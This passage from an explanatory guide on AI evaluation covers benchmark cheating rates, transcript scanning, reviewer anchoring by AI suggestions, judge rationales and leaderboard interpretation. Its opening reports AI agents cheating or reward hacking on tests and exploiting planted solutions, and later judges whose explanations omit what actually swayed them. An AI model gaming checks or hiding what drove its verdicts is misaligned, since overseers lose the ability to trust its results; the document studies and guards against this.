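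Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The next model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have had a rate at least that high, even though OpenAI's models took the four lowest places in Gray Swan's test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the much older GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs on AISI's hacking tests. These tests use different scenarios and definitions, so subtracting a cheating rate on one benchmark from a success rate on another is meaningless. To learn how many of a model's passes were achieved without cheating, someone has to review the transcripts of those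 passes, which outsiders often can't obtain.

### Flagged transcripts or a random sample

Scanners are most useful for finding more examples of a known problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked several ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks against human review. An LLM judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. People can't read everything. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on a single task.

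The rates in the table allow a rough comparison between reading flagged transcripts and reading random ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a shortcut and that reviewers recognise every one they read. GPT-5.4 would flag 70 of those 100 and 144 (16%) of the other 900. Reviewers would find 70 shortcuts by reading all 214 flagged transcripts, compared with about 21 by reading 214 random ones.

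The scanner would still miss 30 shortcuts, and reviewers can estimate that number only by reading some of the 786 unflagged transcripts. If they read 100 of those at random, they would find about 4 more shortcuts, for a total of about 74 in 314 transcripts. They would estimate the overall rate at about 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Reading 314 transcripts at random from the start would give about the same margin but find only about 31 shortcuts. In this example, the scanner helps reviewers find faults to repair but adds almost nothing to the estimate of how common they are.

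Another advantage of random reading is that the reader doesn't have to know what to look for. The four scanners would not have reported the refusals on Cybench, because refusal isn't one of their categories. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving scanners an "other" category for this reason, but a scanner still has to detect that something is odd.

If reviewers find nothing, the number of transcripts they read limits what they can conclude. The chance of finding no faults in n random transcripts is

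(1 − p × s)ⁿ

where p is the share of transcripts with a fault and s is the chance that the reader notices it. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a reader who never misses a fault needs 59 clean transcripts. One who notices 80% of faults needs about 75, and a scanner that notices half needs about 120. At the 17% measured for Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures, the number rises to about 350. These figures assume that people check every flag and dismiss the false ones.

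AISI says that it manually reviews the transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. Manual review gives more assurance than a scan alone, but it depends on reviewers recognising cheating, which AISI expects to become harder as models become more capable.

Some faults don't appear in transcripts. While developing their scanners, Mohl and colleagues planted the correct solution where agents could find it. The agents often ignored it and did the task honestly, and some even failed. This was a serious flaw in the benchmark, but those transcripts showed no sign of it, and a later model might use the solution. Mohl and colleagues suggest running agents that deliberately look for shortcuts, since they are more likely to leave evidence that a scanner or a person can find.

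## How automated suggestions sway human reviewers

Checking an answer looks quicker than working one out, so many annotation tools show people a model's suggestion and ask them to accept or correct it. In the running example, a tester could show reviewers the judge's verdicts on the 300 answers. The risk is anchoring, where seeing a suggestion pulls people's own judgement towards it. At worst, reviewers accept every suggestion without checking it.

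### An experiment with 410 annotators

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and hired 410 crowd workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines during the pandemic. Annotators tagged each excerpt with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

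A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, shown as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or options already highlighted on the form.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how good the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they were still reading, but they chose GPT-4's themes far more often than the control group did.

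| How many of the five annotators chose the theme | Share of GPT-4's themes, control group | Share of GPT-4's themes, groups with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

This makes GPT-4 look much better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key) and recall (the share of the answer key's labels that the model found):

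F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had an average F1 across the themes of 0.47 when scored against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. Llama 3.1 70B's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way when annotators saw its suggestions instead of GPT-4's.

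The suggestions also changed the findings about the conversations. The control group applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common.

The annotators were crowd workers, the themes were subjective, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may be smaller for experts on clearer tasks. The experiment also had no correct answers to compare the labels with. Some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, and some of the new labels may be better than the old ones. Even so, 0.79 isn't an independent test result, because GPT-4's suggestions had influenced the labels it was scored against.

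### Agreement that comes from copying

A judge's calibration set has the same problem if reviewers see the judge's verdicts. Take the judge that passes 60% of answers and agrees with people on 86% of them. Suppose reviewers who see its verdicts copy a random half and decide the rest as they would have alone, and that two reviewers working alone would agree on 80% of answers.

| | Reviewers don't see the verdicts | Reviewers copy half the verdicts |
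|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 86% | 93% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 80% | 88% |
| Human pass rate | 50% | 55% |
| Corrected score (unweighted prediction-powered inference) | 50%, ±4.2 points | 55%, ±3.1 points |

Every figure a tester would normally check has improved, but the corrected score is now wrong. Its interval is narrower and no longer contains the true value of 50%.

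Testers usually cite agreement between reviewers, measured as a percentage or as kappa, as evidence that labels are reliable. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement can overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same suggestions. Adding reviewers for each answer doesn't help much, because a majority vote cancels out unrelated mistakes but keeps those that most reviewers copied from the suggestions.

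### Students and specialists

Some annotators do resist automated suggestions. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 social science students to sort tweets by their attitude to pandemic measures. Seven saw suggestions from a fixed model and rejected more than a quarter of them. They were no more likely to accept suggestions in the second round than in the first. Many of the mistakes they corrected were easy to see, such as treating a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government policy. Few suggestions in the New York experiment can have been so plainly wrong, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

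On 60 tweets with known answers, these seven students were right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for students without suggestions. But the suggestions were right for 97% of those tweets, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher. The result therefore gives little evidence of how well the students handled bad suggestions.

Automated suggestions sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each labeled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it rose for every interview. Unlike the crowd workers, the experts also became much faster with suggestions, going from 96 to 225 words a minute. The study had only four experts and four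 interviews, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

An earlier stage of the same study illustrates how hard it is to notice what a list leaves out, a problem familiar from rubric reviews. Two of the experts drew up a topic list with GPT-4's list in front of them, and two worked without it. The first pair mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and ended with 12, while the second pair ended with 27. The final list all four agreed on included five topics GPT-4 had missed entirely, among them policing and surveillance.

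Medical experiments can show whether people accept wrong suggestions, because the right answers are known. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

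A more recent test found a milder effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment for a wrong one. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. They relied on it more when short of time, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

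The effect may also be weaker in ordinary work. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors with a chatbot's help wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis didn't test how the doctors responded to wrong advice.

### Judges that see earlier scores

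Replacing the human reviewer with a second LLM judge doesn't avoid anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score dropped the most, by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. That prompt also included an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score itself.

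They also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a compliance system, using human labels as the standard. Of 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when the prompt left out the wrong label and only 11.3% when the prompt included it. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy on another set of these messages, but it did not reduce the drop in scores on the one text where they tried it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger.

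*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from a pre-screening step can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the underlying evidence. In a cascade, the second judge and the human reviewer at the end should therefore receive the item without any earlier judge's verdict.

### Labelling before seeing the verdict

The best and simplest remedy for a calibration set is to hide the judge's verdicts from everyone who labels it. This follows from the purpose of the labels, regardless of how strongly any particular reviewer would be swayed. Hiding the verdicts also has little downside if suggestions don't save time, as in the New York experiment, though it would have slowed the policy experts considerably.

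Teams that can't label everything this way can have reviewers label a subsample blind. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained annotators coded 60 responses without seeing the LLM's labels. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged 60 cases without seeing the results of an automated release check. They agreed with the check on only 67% and 63% of cases, and the second person's agreement was no better than chance. The check mainly tested structure, while the people mainly judged content, so not all the disagreements are errors. But reviewers who had seen the results might have reported far fewer disagreements.

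A blind subsample can also measure anchoring, if the tester chooses at random which answers reviewers see with a verdict. The copying in the example above would raise agreement by 7 points, and with 150 answers in each group, the margin of error would be about 7 points. A subsample of a few dozen answers would therefore reveal only the strongest effects.

In escalated cases, where each item needs a correct decision, the judge's opinion may help, and reviewers can see it after recording their own verdict. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this order with showing the AI's answers from the start, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, and they rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's.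 The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its answers from the start improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they also followed its mistakes. Among earlier experiments with lay participants, one found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, and another found no difference.

A second look can still catch human mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that revealed the model's labels only after annotators had made their own. In the cases an expert later re-examined, the annotators' labels were usually right, but they had missed many examples in most categories, often around half. The project chose those cases because they involved disagreements, so people probably miss fewer examples overall.

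Testers should save each reviewer's first label, even if the reviewer later changes it, and evaluate the judge against first labels only. If reviewers reconsider only the items where they disagree with the judge, each label they change to match the judge's raises the agreement rate, while mistakes they share with the judge go unnoticed.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another option is to let the AI gather material and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with raters who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, the kind that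 a cascade would send to people.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

Quotations alone helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, even though the instructions had warned raters several times that the AI could mislead them.

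In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, quotations no longer produced a significant improvement, and the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate than when they worked alone. Showing evidence without a verdict therefore looks most useful for new reviewers. It is less suitable for a calibration set, because the AI still selects which facts reviewers see, and they may miss what the AI missed.

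Showing two possible answers instead of one is a weaker remedy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave lay participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions where the model had low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's top answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

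### Planted errors and the effort of disagreeing

Testers can check whether reviewers are paying attention by including items with known answers. The 2021 study included such tweets, but nearly all of them came with a correct suggestion, so they could not have exposed a student who accepted everything. One student did accept almost every suggestion, and the researchers noticed only because that student spent less than a second on each tweet, while everyone else took at least seven.

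A tester can detect rubber-stamping only if the known items come with wrong suggestions. The blind calibration set is a good source of these. In the running example, it contains 42 answers on which people disagreed with the judge. Once a second person has confirmed that the judge was wrong, the tester can show those answers to new reviewers with the judge's original verdicts. These errors are more realistic than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a catch rate of about 70%, with a 95% interval from roughly 48% to 85%, so 20 planted errors are enough to identify a careless reviewer but not to rank the careful ones. Planting errors measures rubber-stamping, but none of these studies tested whether it also makes reviewers more careful.

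The design of a review form may affect reviewers' accuracy more than bonuses do. In a preregistered experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested emissions figures, some deliberately wrong, against tables in company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag an error. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, and this attitude predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. Requiring a written justification for overruling an AI judge, but not for agreeing with it, would probably have the same effect as requiring the right figure. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes the incentive to agree, but makes every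 review slower.

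## Whether a judge's explanation helps the reader check it

A developer deciding whether to believe a single verdict relies a lot on what the judge returned with the score. In the benefits chatbot example, the answer about heating bills ends with "Apply as soon as you can" but leaves out the deadline. Suppose the judge mistakes that sentence for the deadline and gives the answer 16 of 16 points under rubric B, when it deserves 10. The table shows this mistake in five forms.

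| Form of verdict | What the judge returns | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 100% | Nothing, short of grading the answer again |
| Score with a rationale | 100%. "Accurate and clear, and explains how and when to apply." | Whether the description fits the answer, though the mistake is in one word ("when") and easy to miss |
| Verdict per criterion | Eligibility, where to apply, plain language, deadline: all met | Each criterion separately, by looking for a deadline in the answer |
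| Verdict with quoted evidence | Deadline met: "Apply as soon as you can" | Whether the quotation is in the answer and gives a date, which it doesn't |
| Verdict with stated confidence | Deadline met, confidence 0.55; the other three above 0.95 | The deadline first, but with no hint of what might be wrong |

Quoted evidence is most useful when a judge credits an answer with giving a deadline that it never gave. Software can confirm that the quotation is genuine, and a person can see within seconds that it contains no date. Quoted evidence is less useful when the judge overlooks a deadline that the answer did give, because the judge has nothing to quote and the reader has to search the whole answer.

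A rationale can also accompany a correct verdict without being any use for finding the fault. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven judges pairs of answers in which one answer had a planted error. They then measured how often a correct choice came with a rationale that identified the error. On the harder pairs, the share was 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44.4% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer relying on Flash would often know which answer was worse but not what to fix. (Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed the rationales, and the team compared its assessments with human ones on a sample of 120.)

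Every judge had trouble with omissions like the missing deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, but on the harder pairs, which at least one judge had got wrong, it chose the right answer only 59.2% of the time when the planted error was an omission. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of the seven judges on omissions scored about 73%. The rates on ordinary pairs would be higher.

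### Reasons that experts accept

A rationale is plausible if an expert finds it convincing, and faithful if it matches what drove the verdict. Plausibility is easier to measure because testers can ask experts. Two studies from 2026 did this and got nearly opposite results, though both concern the grading of educational work, not of AI models.

In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 12 science teaching units from 0 to 3 on nine criteria and gave a reason for each score. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score and each reason. On average, they agreed with 69.6% of the scores and 86.1% of the reasons.

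Almost all of that gap comes from Claude Sonnet 4. The experts agreed with 37.0% of its scores but 81.6% of its reasons. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro together, the figures were about 86% and 88%. Claude seems to have noticed much the same things as the experts but marked them more harshly. In one lesson, pupils design insulation to keep a cup of water warm. Claude gave the lesson a 1, partly because pupils didn't have to explain why their design worked. Gemini gave it a 3 because pupils analysed real temperature data and revised their designs. An expert could accept both reasons and still not know what the score should be, because that depends on how much each observation counts, which the rubric has to specify.

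The high agreement with Gemini and GPT-4o is also weaker evidence than it looks. All 12 units came from programmes already recognised for their quality, and Gemini's average score was 2.96 out of 3, so a judge that gave everything full marks might have done about as well. The experts saw the models' scores and reasons before giving their own opinions, which may have anchored them. They also often disagreed with each other (kappa was between 0.29 and 0.49, depending on the subject).

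*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated system, based mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, that graded calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, and wrote feedback for the students. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of the results. More than 90% of the scores were within one point of the reviewer's own, but the reviewers judged 10.67% of the evaluations (about 410) incorrect. They rated 79.79% fully correct and 9.55% acceptable.

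"Within one point" is a generous standard when some of the questions were worth only three or four points. It also doesn't measure whether the feedback is correct, and feedback can be wrong even when the score is right. Some of the errors came from misread handwriting. In others, the system took marks off for valid methods that the rubric didn't list, or was too lenient towards explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained faulty reasoning. An LLM judge could easily be too lenient towards a chatbot's answer in the same way, since chatbots are good at producing text that looks like a correct answer.

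A tester who plans to show rationales to users should have people check the rationales separately from the scores, because agreement on one doesn't establish that the other is right.

### Rationales that leave out the cause

Experts can't tell whether a judge's explanation is faithful just by reading it, because a convincing reason may have had nothing to do with the verdict. Testers have to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, they can check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

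Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with false labels. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. A label under each text gave an invented fact about it, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices changed. The table gives some of the more informative results.

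| Judge and task | Label | Shift in choices after the swap | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Year written | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, creative writing | Year written | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, creative writing | Author's education | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Year written | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |

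Claude 3 Haiku's rationales gave no hint that the year mattered, although it often decided the judge's choice. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which could excuse leaving out a minor influence but not a 71-point shift. In the last row, Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, yet the label barely affected its choices, so a mention isn't good evidence of influence either. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any judge. All six judges are now old, and the rates may be quite different in current models.

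Asking for a more detailed rationale doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed five small open models pairs of equivalent summaries with false labels saying what kind of system wrote each one, then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a verdict and a short explanation changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Judges told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first changed a similar share, 76% to 82%. In a separate test with padding added to one summary, the four-criteria prompt did worse, shifting verdicts towards the padded summary by 9 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 points for the simpler prompt.

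Fixing the evidence before the verdict did help. The judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then had to score from those notes alone, without changing them. Verdict changes after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%, and padding moved verdicts by at most 2 points. Some of that stability may come from the method itself, because fixed notes leave less room for a new verdict. Stable verdicts also don't show that the explanations are faithful, since a judge could make the same mistake every time and explain it with the same irrelevant quotation. But a reader can at least check the notes against the quotations.

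### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An unfaithful rationale could still be useful if it draws attention to the right part of an answer. Most experiments on this use AI answers to questions rather than a judge's verdicts on another model, but the reader's task is similar because in both cases the reader must decide whether to accept a conclusion that comes with reasons.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Few could have solved the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

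| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

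Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, every type of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning did as well as the two-sided arguments. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The rise in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 58.0%, could therefore easily be due to chance.

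Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided arguments and 57% for the full reasoning, but the one-sided argument was not the format that helped them most. A developer who picks a format by user preference may well pick the wrong one.

The Google DeepMind experiment from the previous section is larger and helps separate the effect of a verdict from the effect of the reasons for it. When the AI fact-checker was wrong, showing raters only its verdict or only its reasoning caused no statistically detectable drop in their accuracy. Showing the verdict with the reasoning did lower their accuracy, as did showing the verdict with only a confidence score. Jain and colleagues also tried paying a bonus for accuracy, but raters still relied too much on the AI.

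In their version of two-sided explanations, raters saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. The write-ups did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, but they didn't help when it was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The write-ups contained twice as much text as any other format, and raters may have ignored them.

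The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered 72.5% of questions correctly when they saw an LLM's explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's prediction. The AI alone scored 60%. With explanations, participants agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct predictions but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

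The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. A law school question usually contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a reader can notice where a bad explanation fails. A rater checking a fact about the world, or a student facing a physics problem they can't solve, has much less to test an explanation against. If so, a judge's rationale should help most when each claim refers to something the reader can see, such as a sentence in the answer or a line in the rubric, and least when the reader has to trust the judge about a medical or legal fact.

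Arguments can sway people even on familiar questions they hardly need help answering. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by LLMs for or against an answer shifted these ratings. They shifted LLMs' own ratings more, which is another reason not to pass one judge's rationale to the next.

### Ties that hide real differences

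A judge comparing two answers can express uncertainty by declaring a tie. A tie is right if the answers are equally good, and reasonable if people can't agree which is better. But the judge may also declare a tie because its instructions stop it from using a difference that people can see.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tried to remove a bias in judges, which tend to prefer answers that display source labels and citations even when the content is the same. On one set of equivalent pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. The preference disappeared when the instructions to ignore the labels and citations were strict enough.

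The researchers then tried the same instructions on 100 pairs with a real difference. In each pair, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but a necessary step in the reasoning was missing or weaker in the one with citations. Two people independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more complete answer only 71.5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%. Under the strictest prompt, Claude chose it 11% of the time, DeepSeek 15% and GPT-5.5 2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

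The judges arguably followed the prompt, since a tie is a fair verdict when correctness comes first and both answers are correct. Zhao, Wang and Chen also included the strictest prompt as a stress test, not as a recommendation. But a tester might not notice the ties, because both of the obvious checks would have come out well. The bias was gone, and the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time in tests where one answer was plainly wrong.

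When a judge misses differences between answers, models also look more alike. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 60 of 100 questions and model B to the other 40. A perfect judge would score them 60 to 40. Now suppose a judge picks the better answer in 15% of cases and otherwise declares a tie, which counts as half a win for each model. A would get 9 wins and 85 ties, or 51.5 points, and B would get 48.5. A still leads, but by 3 points instead of 20, and the tester would need about seven times as many questions to establish that A is better.

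Zhao, Wang and Chen avoided most of the loss by splitting the judge's work in two. One call turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, the completeness of its reasoning and any unsupported claims, with the citations removed. A second call compares the records. With this method, the five judges they tested chose the more complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. The method cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. The first call does part of the judging, because it has to note what is missing, so the comparison may account for little of the improvement.

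A safeguard that takes less work is to have people compare a random sample of the tied pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they mostly can't choose either, the ties are probably sound. If they usually agree on which answer is better, the judge's prompt is making it miss differences that the score should reflect.

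## What a reader needs to interpret a published result

Someone reading a leaderboard usually sees only a model, a benchmark and a number, while a developer checking one verdict can look at the answer, the criterion and the quoted evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems.

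### What "0.994 on MATH" leaves out

Reuel and colleagues trace this score through five levels.

| Level | Entry for this score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Family | MATH | A group of related benchmarks |
| Composite | Artificial Analysis | A collection of benchmarks published together, here by an independent testing firm |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 | A particular set of questions and scoring method |
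| Split | Advanced maths | A category within the benchmark |
| Metric | Accuracy | The scoring rule |

The path limits the claim to MATH-500, which contains 500 of the 12,500 problems in MATH. If the score covers all 500, GPT-5 solved 497, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.3% to 99.8%. A half-point lead over another model would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-5 is better.

Who ran the test matters much more. Three organisations have reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. That gap is 71 problems, far too many to be chance. The organisations may have used different prompts, answer-matching rules or length limits. A model that reaches the length limit before it finishes reasoning gets no credit, even if it was about to give the right answer.

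The 98.9% also comes from Artificial Analysis, and Reuel and colleagues don't explain why it differs from the 99.4% in their example. GPT-5 has several levels of reasoning effort, so the two figures may reflect different settings. A single run on 500 problems can't produce 98.9%, since each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. The 98.9% is probably an average over several runs, and a reader would need to know how many.

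A baseline helps a reader judge whether a score is impressive. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 problems from their MATH benchmark to a few people. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, and a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics solved 8. This shows that the problems are hard for most people. But 20 problems are too few for a precise comparison, so the medallist's score of 90% has a confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. Other models' scores are also a useful baseline. If most leading models score above 95%, a score of 99.4% doesn't help much in choosing between them.

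### What a percentage is a share of

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models can decline to answer. In November 2026 it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Many readers would take this to mean that 59% of the model's answers were false. It actually means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it guessed on 59% and declined the rest:

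hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The number of wrong answers therefore also depends on the model's accuracy. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra, assumed to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with an invented model that answers fewer correctly but declines more often.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming 60% accuracy | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 30 |
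| Wrong answers | 24 | 28 |
| Questions declined | 16 | 42 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 28% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 28% | 48% |

The invented model has a much lower hallucination rate but gives more wrong answers, and nearly half the answers it gives are wrong. The hallucination rate is still a reasonable measure of what a model does when it doesn't know something. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last row, which applies only to questions about as hard as the ones in the test.

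### A full report of a judged score

When an LLM judge did the scoring, the reader also needs to know how often it was wrong. Suppose the 10,000 answers in the running example came from the benefits chatbot. The company could publish a pass rate of 60%, or it could publish this:

> We estimate that 50% of the chatbot's answers meet our rubric (95% interval: 45.5% to 54.5%). The estimate covers 10,000 questions that users asked in March, with one answer per question and the chatbot's normal settings. An LLM judge passed 60% of the answers. Benefits advisers labelled a random 300 without seeing the judge's verdicts, and we used their labels to correct the score. The judge passed 90% of the answers the advisers considered good and 30% of those they considered bad. Our staff also answered a sample of the same questions, and 72% of their answers passed.

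The longer version shows that the correction moved the score by 10 points, and that the chatbot does worse than the staff it might replace. It also lets an outsider assess whether the correction would still be valid for a later version of the chatbot. The company should also link to the rubric, give the judge's name, version and prompt, and say how often the advisers agreed with each other.

### Evaluation Cards and the public record

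Few published results come with this much detail. To show what is missing, Reuel and colleagues built a website, also called Evaluation Cards, that gathers results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. They designed it after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing about a dozen people who run evaluations or use them in policy work.

The site gives each score its five-level path and adds four signals:

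- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the basic settings someone would need to run the test again.
- **Completeness:** how many of 28 fields are filled in, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring method and known limitations.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries.
- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between setups or organisations.

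Readers can view the same record in two modes. The research mode lists each missing setting by name. The summary mode, which is the default, gives the same information in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees liked the site, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. But the team recruited them through its own contacts and has not yet tested systematically whether the site helps people interpret results correctly.

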